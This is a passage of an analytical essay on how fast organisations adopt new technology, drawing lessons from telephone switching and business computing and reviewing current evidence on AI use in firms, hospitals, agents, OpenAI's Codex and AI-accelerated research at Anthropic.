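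The study gives less direct evidence about which uses spread first, because it compares organisations and doesn't sort their uses of computers by how much redesign each needed. It does show that many workplaces built new applications on servers and left old ones on mainframes, whose total capacity kept growing. Workplaces often used servers for new work first, while the most deeply embedded routines stayed on mainframes. An insurer might likewise try AI on a new kind of policy before changing its established claims process.

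Many workplaces that replaced an old system kept it running for a while in case the new one failed. Bresnahan and Greenstein thought switching was becoming easier, and their statistical model supported this view. Their raw counts look less encouraging, because the share of the switches they identified that involved adding servers a year before cutting mainframe capacity rose from a quarter in 1989–1991 to half in 1992–1994.

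### The telephone operator's many jobs

Telephone operators originally connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine that could do this, and engineers later adapted it to respond to a dial on the caller's telephone. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why replacing operators took nearly ninety years at a company that had plenty of money, skilled engineers and its own equipment factory.

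Connecting a call looks like one step that a machine could take over. But operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, found numbers for people and helped in emergencies, and AT&T had designed the rest of its business around them. To remove the operator from local calls, the company had to change much else:

- It gave customers new telephones and directories, and taught them to dial through newspapers, films and demonstrations.
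- It redesigned its numbers. Callers in large cities had asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters on the dial to let them spell the start of the name.
- It rewired exchanges, sometimes in new buildings, and found other ways to time calls and help callers.
- It hired maintenance workers, and temporary operators for the months before each change.
- It revised its accounts and asked regulators to approve new prices, while newspapers and eventually Congress questioned the loss of jobs.

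Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why a company might refuse a machine that does one step more cheaply. Suppose each activity in the business, such as billing, has its own task and also depends on switching. Without any savings, an activity costs 1. Automating either the task or the switching saves α/2, and using the same kind of technology for both, whether people or machines, saves β. The cost of each activity is then

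- 1 − β if people do everything,
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the switching, and
- 1 − α − β if machines do everything.

With invented values of 0.2 for α and 0.15 for β, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. The switching machine saves 0.10 on its own, but its mismatch with the company's other activities adds 0.15, so costs rise by 0.05. Automating everything has by far the lowest running cost, but the company must first pay to change every activity. It may make sense to keep the operators until the machines improve or the company has enough customers to spread that cost.

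Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate α or β, so their model shows only that such a trap is possible. They also used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that adopted automatic switching with similar cities that hadn't yet. After the change, the telephone industry in the adopting cities employed about 36% fewer operators, but roughly 10% more clerks and 14% more electrical engineers. Jobs changed well beyond the switchboard, as one would expect if the machine required a wider reorganisation. Job counts can't show how difficult that reorganisation was or how long it held the company back.

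### Why small towns waited

The ninety years include two delays with different causes. In the first thirty, both organisational obstacles and the limits of the technology slowed adoption. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The company didn't start advising its local subsidiaries to install it until 1917, and then only in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. Nobody can say how much of those thirty years AT&T spent waiting for better machines rather than working out how to use them.

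After 1919 the company knew how to automate, and the remaining delay had more to do with the size of towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion. As a city grew, operators had to handle more complicated connections, and the cost of serving each new customer rose. Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual switching as proportional to the number of possible connections. On that assumption, automating a town with a tenth as many subscribers saves only about a hundredth as much, but still requires paying for a new exchange.

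The dates match this account.

| City's size rank in 1910 | Share with some automatic switching by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

By 1940, twenty-one years after Norfolk, 60% of the telephones in AT&T's system had automatic switching, despite the Great Depression and even though more than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas. AT&T spent most of the next four decades extending it to places where the machines had barely been worth buying, such as Santa Catalina, which had about 2,000 residents when it got dial telephones.

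Some independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's automatic switching system for rural exchanges before AT&T used it anywhere, because they couldn't afford operators through the night. The system gave their customers night service they otherwise wouldn't have had. AI could similarly reach places with few doctors or lawyers before it reaches well-staffed ones.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its interest in cutting costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators often allowed higher prices after a company invested in equipment, which gave AT&T a reason to buy the machines. They add that Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But both countries had state-run telephone services, so neither shows how fast competing companies would have automated. The late conversion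 of small towns is therefore weak evidence about a market in which AI suppliers compete and a customer in a village can use the same model as one in a city. The cost of redesigning the work could still deter a small organisation, because it may be nearly as high for a hundred claims a year as for a hundred thousand.

### Buying computers and learning to use them

Computers themselves spread much faster than automatic switching. Greenstein, in *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, compared the typical mainframe in use with the best available between 1968 and 1983. The typical machine improved as quickly as the best one and was never more than six or seven years behind. He found little evidence that slow adoption of new hardware explained the long wait for economic benefits. Anyone who expects AI's benefits to take decades because those of computers did therefore has to attribute the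 earlier delay to how people used the machines.

In a 1992 study of business computing in the United States, the sociologist Paul Attewell offered a reason for the remaining delay. He argued that companies had usually heard of computers and could see their value, but did not know how to run them. Many therefore hired service bureaus, outside firms that processed customers' data on their own machines and returned the results. Service bureaus and consultants lowered the barrier by learning things once on behalf of many customers. As computers became simpler and expertise spread, companies brought the work in-house.

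Suppliers already sell most AI as a service, so users can skip much of the technical learning that Attewell described. This should shorten the lag, especially for tasks that vary little between companies, such as payroll. A supplier will find it harder to learn how an insurer's fraud unit and complaints desk depend on its adjusters.

Bresnahan returned to the question with Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt in a 2002 study of American firms. They found that firms tended to gain more from each of three changes, using more information technology, reorganising work and introducing new products or services, when they also made the other two. Firms that made these changes also tended to employ more skilled workers. The finding fits the insurers' experience, in which merging the files produced much of the benefit, and extends it to the computers of the 1980s and 1990s.

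These results don't prove that reorganising a firm raises the return on its computers. A well-managed firm may buy better technology, reorganise sensibly and launch successful products because its managers are good at all three. The results also don't show whether firms reorganise before they buy computers, at the same time or years later.

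## What ordinary firms and hospitals use AI for

Historians of business computing had to rely on company archives and equipment lists. Researchers studying AI can also use payment records, frequent surveys and office software logs. Most of this evidence fits the claim that uses that suit existing routines spread first, at least outside the technology industry. But few researchers set out to test that claim, and some of their measurements would support it even if it were wrong.

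### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The question covered only AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about any business function and the share jumped to about 18%. Many firms were apparently using AI for supporting work, such as marketing, that they didn't count as production.

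The share of U.S. firms using AI has kept growing. It was between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to 4 October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

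Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) attributes the differences to who each source covers and what it counts as adoption. The table adds two more surveys, from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

| Source | Who it covers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | American businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
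| Ramp, a payments company | American businesses in its transaction data | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69%, published February 2026 |
| McKinsey, a consultancy | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |
| Allen | American workers | Using generative AI for work | About 41%, November 2025 |

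Small firms dominate the Census count because most businesses are small, while 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. In Ramp's data, a company with one subscription counts the same as one that has rebuilt a department. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

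### What employees do with it

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, analyses more detailed answers that the Bureau collected early in 2026. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45%. Workers mostly used generative AI for writing, analysing documents and looking up information. Two thirds of firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it.

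Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in their operations to accommodate it, were more likely to report job cuts. After allowing for those two factors, the researchers found that firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to report them. That is roughly the difference between the insurer's letter software and its AI settlements. A clerk can draft ten kinds of document with AI and keep the same job, but a claims department that changes how it works may need fewer adjusters.

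*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses usage records to follow organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that companies buy for their staff, between January 2024 and March 2026. The amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had it in June 2025, the amount grew about fourfold. The total therefore rose by about six times its June level, and increased use by existing customers accounted for about three of those six, or half the increase.

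The researchers examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, each in its sixth month of using the product. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of active users, executives and founders 9%, and finance and marketing staff about 5% each. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, while managers sent fewer.

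An automated classifier then sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 of the organisations into 60 kinds of task. In a given week, more than half of active users worked on documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical work with software or data. Many also drafted messages, looked up facts or asked for an overview of a topic. Finance firms asked more about tax and retailers more about marketing, but writing and communication were among the most common tasks in every major industry.

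These are single steps that one employee can hand to AI without telling anyone, which fits the claim that AI suited to existing routines spreads first. But the result partly depends on the product studied. Employees use a chatbot for their own tasks, whereas a company that wanted AI to settle claims would probably connect a model directly to its claims system, and that use would not appear in the data. Chatterji and colleagues also point out that they did not measure changes in organisational routines. All five either work for OpenAI or were paid by it as contractors.

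### What large companies report to investors

Redesign should be easier to find in companies' descriptions of their own business. American companies listed on the stock market must file an annual report, the 10-K, and the law forbids materially misleading statements in it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) extracted the paragraphs about AI from the reports of 510 large companies from 2016 to 2025. The researchers had a language model score each company's AI adoption each year from 1 (no current use) to 5 (central to strategy and embedded across the business), and checked its scores by hand.

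In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they use AI in production and expect a financial result from it. The combined share was 5% in 2022. Two thirds of these advanced users were technology companies. Among other companies, the most common score was 3, which means they use AI in particular products or processes but have not yet stated its financial importance.

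| Industry, 2025 | 1: No current use | 2: Exploring | 3: In specific processes | 4: In production | 5: Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 0% | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Health care equipment and services | 6% | 11% | 51% | 26% | 6% |
| Insurance | 4% | 26% | 61% | 9% | 0% |
| Banks | 8% | 0% | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Utilities | 48% | 13% | 35% | 3% | 0% |

Nearly every large insurer was at least exploring AI, but none had embedded it throughout the business. Banks and insurers were also among the last to leave their mainframes in the 1990s. In every industry except technology, companies at level 3 greatly outnumber those at level 5, which fits the claim that AI suited to existing routines spreads first.

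The scores are an imperfect measure of redesign. Meta scores 5 largely because AI ranks the posts and advertisements that make up its business, which involves no change to an older routine. A company could also rebuild its back office around AI and barely mention it to investors. The industry averages correlate well with the Census survey (0.76) and Ramp's 2025 payment data (0.87). But those sources measure only whether firms use AI, so the agreement does not confirm that the scores capture how deeply firms use it.

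### An experiment with email and meetings

These counts cannot separate a tool's fit with existing routines from its price or quality, because different uses involve different tools. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to doing so. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft recruited 66 large firms to test Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside its email, meeting and document software. The firms put forward 7,137 workers, and a random half received access. Firms agreed to keep the two groups separate for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, in meetings and on documents, but the researchers did not see the contents.

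Copilot could summarise an email chain and draft a reply, produce notes and action items from a meeting, and write a document or answer questions about one. Over 90% of workers with access tried it, and the average worker used it in 41% of weeks.

The researchers estimated two effects. The first compares everyone who was offered Copilot, including people who ignored it, with everyone who was not. The second is the effect on regular users, meaning those who used it in at least half the weeks. The second effect is approximately the first divided by the increase in the share of regular users that the offer produced. For email, 1.29 ÷ 3.56 is about 0.36, so the offer must have turned roughly 36 in every 100 workers into regular users.

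| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of the offer | Effect of regular use | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 | Yes |
| Hours in blocks free of email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 | Yes |
| Email threads answered | 13.56 | −0.10 | −0.24 | No |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 | No |
| Hours in recurring meetings | 2.32 | +0.03 | +0.06 | No |
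| Documents completed as main editor | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 | No |

Regular users spent 31% less time on email and answered about as many threads as before. The figure may be somewhat too high because it includes any time that occasional users saved. The saving appeared within a month and lasted for the rest of the study.

People used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else, but their meetings did not get shorter. The margin of error for regular users rules out a reduction of more than about two minutes a week. The number of documents for which a worker was the main editor also barely changed, so people do not seem to have taken on different responsibilities. They finished documents about 25% sooner when colleagues had also edited them, perhaps because Copilot helped them keep up with other people's changes.

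Workers can change how they handle their own inbox, but to shorten a weekly meeting they have to persuade everyone who attends, and someone has to decide what the group will now settle in writing. The only change in meetings was that workers with Copilot were half a percentage point more likely to arrive late or leave early, which a person can do alone.

The main difference between email and meetings in the experiment was whether colleagues also had to change how they worked. The same people used the same software from one supplier, under the same licence and in the same months. The price was identical for both uses, and no regulator prevented a firm from shortening its meetings.

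Dillon and colleagues considered another explanation, that AI made meetings more useful and people held more of them, which cancelled out any time saved. That should have changed the kinds of meetings people attended, but those hardly changed. Coordination is the better explanation, though the experiment does not prove it.

The design also made coordination unusually hard. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with access. Workers with more such colleagues showed no clear difference in meetings from those with fewer, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. A firm that gave it to everyone and told managers to cut meetings might have got a different result. The experiment shows which changes happen without such a decision by management.

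### How much companies let agents do alone

Agents could in principle take over whole sequences of steps. To learn how companies use them, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025 (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main results cover 86 agents already in use or in a pilot.

Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the first figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Company employees were the main users of 52% of the agents, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Teams often use an agent internally first, because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is close by to catch them.

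Of 20 teams interviewed about their AI agents, 16 had set the order of the work in advance, usually by copying an existing business process. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them. One, for example, investigated software faults and wrote a report, and an engineer decided what to do. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests before any change went live.

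These agents resemble the insurer's letter software much more than its AI settlements. They work within steps people have already laid out, and a person usually approves the result. The number of steps is only a rough guide, since an agent might make thirty harmless searches or do serious damage with one payment. But the other findings suggest that teams also held agents back from riskier actions.

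38% of respondents said their main difficulty was technical performance, including reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. New models did not always help. Some teams found that an upgrade broke an agent they had carefully adjusted to the old model's behaviour, so they kept both models running. AI companies can use each new model immediately, but an ordinary firm may first have to test and repair its existing agents.

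Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed rates for all agents. The findings are also based on the models of 2025, so they are good evidence of how companies handled agents they did not fully trust, but weaker evidence of how companies will handle better ones.

### Early losses in factories

Firms that reorganise around AI can lose money at first. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI in 2017 and 2021. The technology came before chatbots and was mostly software that, for example, predicts when a machine will fail or recognises defective parts. Their companion article, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), reports that 22.8% of plants used some AI by 2021.

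McElheran and colleagues combined plants' answers into an index of AI use. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had total factor productivity about 1.3% lower than a similar plant. They also used a statistical method that isolates plants whose adoption depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44% for those plants. An estimate that large is a poor guide to a typical factory, and they do not treat it as one. Still, the estimates were negative on average across a range of methods.

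Along with the losses, plants using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs in the short run. Part of the dip in their productivity J-curve was therefore a real loss of output, which better accounting would not remove.

Older plants did worst. About half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked, such as regular performance reviews and routines for reporting problems on the line. This fits Nelson and Winter's view that firms store their knowledge in routines. Younger plants, like the newer cotton mills in France, had fewer established routines to lose. Among them, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% faster growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

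Over the same four years, firms that used more AI also increased employment, while manufacturing as a whole lost jobs. But these later gains cover only businesses that survived, and the researchers can't tell when losses turned into gains because they don't know exactly when each plant adopted AI. The large-company study shows a weak version of the same pattern. Technology companies with little or no AI had an average profit margin of 14.4%, compared with 12.4% for those with AI in particular processes and 17.4% for those that had embedded it deeply. However, the companies at each level are different, and stronger firms may simply adopt more AI.

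The factory evidence supports the claim of a lag, at least for benefits, which took years to appear. It also complicates the claim that AI that fits existing routines spreads first. Nearly a quarter of plants had adopted AI by 2021, before language models could write a usable letter, and some of that AI was demanding and disruptive. Which uses came first depended partly on what AI could do at the time.

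### Clinical notes and illness warnings

Health care allows a comparison of two AI uses within one heavily regulated sector. One is software that turns the conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note for the medical record. The doctor corrects and signs the note, and the nurse, the pharmacist and the billing office receive the same kind of note as before. Judged by the four questions used to distinguish the insurer's two uses, this software fits existing routines closely, provided the doctor actually reads the draft.

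Software that predicts illness, such as Epic's sepsis tool, also looks like a good fit at first. But the hospital gains nothing from a warning unless someone does something they would not otherwise have done. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will develop a dangerous infection, and the software catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will send

0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 980 = 16 + 98 = 114 warnings

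and only about one in seven will be right. The hospital has to decide who answers the warnings, how quickly, whether that person may order tests without a doctor, and which other work will wait. If it decides none of this, the nurses will probably learn to ignore the software. A note that contains a few errors still saves typing, but a mostly wrong warning creates work.

Few doctors in the American Medical Association survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, which gives some support to the idea that AI spreads first where it fits existing routines. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built an agent for another kind of medical paperwork, requests for insurers to approve treatment. The agent always checked the patient's coverage first, then the medical need, then possible risks. Experts reviewed the cases with low confidence scores and a random sample of the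 others.

Hospitals were already using prediction tools, including Epic's sepsis warnings, before ChatGPT existed. A supplier could add such a tool to a record system that the hospital already owned, so the tools were easy to install but hard to benefit from. Installation dates therefore make prediction look like the earlier success, contrary to the claim that AI that fits existing routines spreads first. That claim holds up better in hospitals if it is limited to uses that people rely on and benefit from, which are harder to count than installations.

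Kent Applied puts AI use at 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses in early October 2026, three percentage points above the figure for all businesses. That sector includes dentists and nurseries as well as hospitals, and the survey does not separate AI used for notes from AI used for predictions. The comparison between the two tools therefore rests more on how they work than on how many hospitals use each.

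### Other explanations

Firms might favour uses that fit existing routines for other reasons, such as price. A subscription for drafting letters costs less than a new claims system, and in the companion article on factories, McElheran and colleagues list cost and a lack of suitable uses among the obstacles to adoption. But much of the cost of an ambitious use comes from reorganising, which the routine explanation already includes. The price of the AI itself seems to matter less. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered it negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the agents saved, and chose the most capable models they could get.

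Regulation may decide which uses a bank or hospital attempts, but it can't explain much of the general pattern. Health care is more regulated than most industries and uses AI slightly more, and finance was among the leading fields for AI agents. In the Copilot experiment, a worker's firm explained more than five times as much of the variation in how often they used the tool as their industry did, although rules differ mainly between industries. Managers, training and habits within each firm are more likely causes.

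The unreliability of models is a stronger rival explanation for why AI that fits existing routines spreads first. People who build agents rank reliability as their biggest problem and respond by keeping a person in charge, which produces uses that fit those routines. But a survey of another profession suggests that unreliability isn't the whole explanation, so better models may not bring redesign quickly. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026) surveyed 443 designers for *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* and found that worries about accuracy were about as common among AI users as among non-users. The only obstacle that clearly separated the two groups was doubt that AI would be useful, which 40.5% of non-users and 16.4% of users cited. Nearly half the respondents were in Iran, and they volunteered through social media and personal contacts, so the result may not apply to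 other designers, let alone insurers. It also concerns whether people use AI at all, and reliability probably matters more when nobody checks the output.

Too little time may have passed for large effects to appear. Most firms have had language models for less than four years, and the Copilot experiment lasted six months. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, after almost no effect in the last three. Businesses have become better at predicting their own near-term use of AI. In a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. But firms that can predict whether they will use AI may still misjudge how much it will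 change them.

This explanation is compatible with the order claim, which predicts that redesign comes after a delay, but it means that current data can't show how long the delay will be. ChatGPT Enterprise records contain one sign that the delay depends on more than each firm's own learning. Early in 2026, use accelerated at the same time among organisations that had adopted the product in different years. If experience alone had driven the growth, the earliest adopters should have sped up first. A more likely cause is something that reached all of them together, such as a better product. Better AI can evidently make people use it much more within months, but an employee may send four times as many messages without changing where any decision or check takes place.

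## Where work is already being rebuilt around AI agents

AI companies, software teams and new firms face the fewest obstacles to reorganising around agents. If capable agents can speed up transformation, as some forecasters expect, work there should already be changing.

### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released Codex, an agent that writes, tests and repairs software. People now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records up to 11 June 2026 to compare individuals on free or personal plans, organisational users with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff.

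The researchers mostly measured use in output tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model generates. They calculated Codex's share of the combined tokens from Codex and ChatGPT.

| | Individuals | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who had recently used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
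| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring job, such as a team's way of preparing a report.

The first two rows differ so much because agents generate far more text than chatbots. If nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens a month with ChatGPT and a tenth engineer generates 91,000 with Codex, Codex accounts for 91% of the team's tokens, though only one engineer uses it. Among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, Codex generated 88.3% of all tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. The 63.3% in the table therefore greatly overstates the share of employees who work with agents.

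At OpenAI, agents spread first in software engineering, where automatic tests catch many mistakes, but other departments followed within months. In January 2026, engineers already generated more than half their tokens with Codex, while the legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. Codex's share of tokens in those teams reached about 20% in early April and 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time.

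### Why the three groups differ

People in all three groups can use similar models, so Johnston and colleagues reason that the groups would look much the same if model ability alone determined use. They attribute the gap to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, employees' skills and arrangements for reviewing the work. OpenAI's staff have all of these, along with unlimited use and colleagues who know the product well. The gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations limit the pace of change more than models do.

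Other differences between the groups also contribute to the gap. Many individuals ask ChatGPT private questions that don't call for an agent, so their low share doesn't necessarily mean they are behind. Some businesses use a rival's agent, such as Claude Code, which OpenAI's records don't include. OpenAI's employees have a reason to prefer their employer's product.

The study also suggests that OpenAI's business customers are roughly six months to a year behind OpenAI, because their use in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI's own in the second half of 2025. But they would have to repeat OpenAI's unusually quick spring to catch up on that schedule, and companies that already pay for ChatGPT are probably keener on AI than most. The comparison also measures only which tool people use, not whether they have reorganised their work.

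### Several agents at once, and tasks of a day or more

Running several agents at once is a better sign that work has changed. More than one in ten Codex users ran three or more at some point in a week, and 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more. People who work this way assign tasks, check progress and review results, much as a manager does. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI ran only one agent at a time.

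The tasks also got larger. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need to do what each user asked without AI.

| Individual Codex users who made at least one such request in the month | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work of an hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Work of eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These figures come from a sample of 0.1% of individual accounts, all held by people who let OpenAI train models on their data. A single long request was enough to put someone in the bottom row for that month. The classifier assessed what people asked for, whether or not Codex did it well.

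Johnston and colleagues also measured how long agents ran. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

Token counts rose even faster. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output tokens rose thirteenfold for the median legal employee at OpenAI and more than fiftyfold for the median researcher. Researchers' discoveries did not necessarily rise as much, because an agent generates text while it plans, runs commands and tries again, and a failed attempt can use more tokens than a successful one. Moving from ChatGPT to Codex raises an employee's count even if they finish the same work as before. Token counts also don't measure whether the result was correct, whether anyone used it or how long someone spent checking it.

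All six researchers work for OpenAI or did the study as its contractors, and OpenAI earns more when customers use more tokens. That is a reason to be careful with their interpretation, though outsiders could not have collected these records.

### Unbroken chains of steps

Agents should save the most time when they can do many steps in a row without stopping for a person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this that treats a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let AI do several steps and check only the last one. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps as a chain, the scientist checks only the report.

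Simplified, the idea works like this at the invented insurer. Three steps of a claim are reading the photographs, finding the relevant clause in the policy and writing the letter. Suppose an employee needs 10 minutes for each step and 5 minutes for any check. The AI gets each step right with probability q and starts again whenever a check fails. On average it needs 1/q attempts to get one step right and 1/q³ attempts to get all three right in a row. The employee's time in minutes is then

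| AI's reliability at each step (q) | All by hand | AI, with a check after each step (15/q) | AI, with one check at the end (5/q³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| 90% | 30 | 17 | 7 |

Suppose the employee can find the policy clause in 2 minutes, which is faster than checking the AI's attempt. Taken alone, that step should stay with the employee. But that would break the chain, so the AI's work before and after the step would need separate checks. At 90% reliability the total would be 5.6 + 2 + 5.6, or about 13 minutes, nearly twice as long as the unbroken chain. The insurer therefore saves time by giving the AI this step too, even though its own staff do it better.

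The position of the steps AI can do therefore matters as well as their number. Five in a row are worth more than five scattered between decisions that only people can make. Improvements in AI may also change little for years, then suddenly make a much longer chain of AI steps worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues suggest this may explain the productivity J-curve. It also gives those who expect fast change a reason to predict a jump after a slow start, at least in work with few interruptions.

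The model assumes that a check takes no longer when it covers more steps. But an adjuster reading a fluent letter may not notice that the AI mistook an old stain for new damage unless they go back to the photographs. If the check took 5 minutes for every step it covered, the chain would take 15/0.9³, or about 21 minutes, longer than checking each step separately.

Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions by combining a list of the tasks in each American occupation, ratings of which tasks AI can do, and Anthropic's data on what people use its model Claude for. People used AI for neighbouring steps far more often than expected by chance. AI was more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also did the steps next to it. People gave AI fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered through the workflow.

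The occupation list doesn't give tasks in order, so the researchers had a language model arrange them. They got consistent results from business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence. This is reasonable evidence that people already use AI in chains. The researchers didn't follow firms before and after they adopted a chain, so they didn't measure how much time chains save.

### New firms

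A founder can arrange the work around long chains from the first day. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kim and co-authors as evidence that technology raises productivity mainly when the organisation changes too. Kim and co-authors gave start-ups the same AI tools and training and varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production around AI.

The experiment separates the effect of knowing how to reorganise work from the effect of having the software, which most studies of AI in firms can't do. Manufacturers who bought electric motors to save coal lacked the same kind of knowledge, and teaching it costs much less than building a new factory. But the experiment is a poor guide to established firms, where managers also need other departments to agree.

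A small organisation that knows AI well can also find that the models aren't good enough. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to test whether AI could do the organisation's work. In October it concluded "not yet", Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI faces few of the obstacles that an insurer does, so the result suggests that what agents can do still limits redesign in some kinds of work. Famous examples of tiny companies with large revenues are weaker evidence, because few people hear about the ones that failed.

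### Faster research at Anthropic

The argument that AI companies will transform themselves first holds only if their heavy use of agents makes better AI arrive sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether it does. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it accepted free use of the company's models.

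METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate depends on how one measures progress.

| Way of measuring | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
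| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the gain to AI. A doubling adds one times the old pace, so on that estimate AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of progress, as in *AI 2027*, they would be improving m times as fast, where

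(m + 1)/2 = 1.8, so m = 2.6

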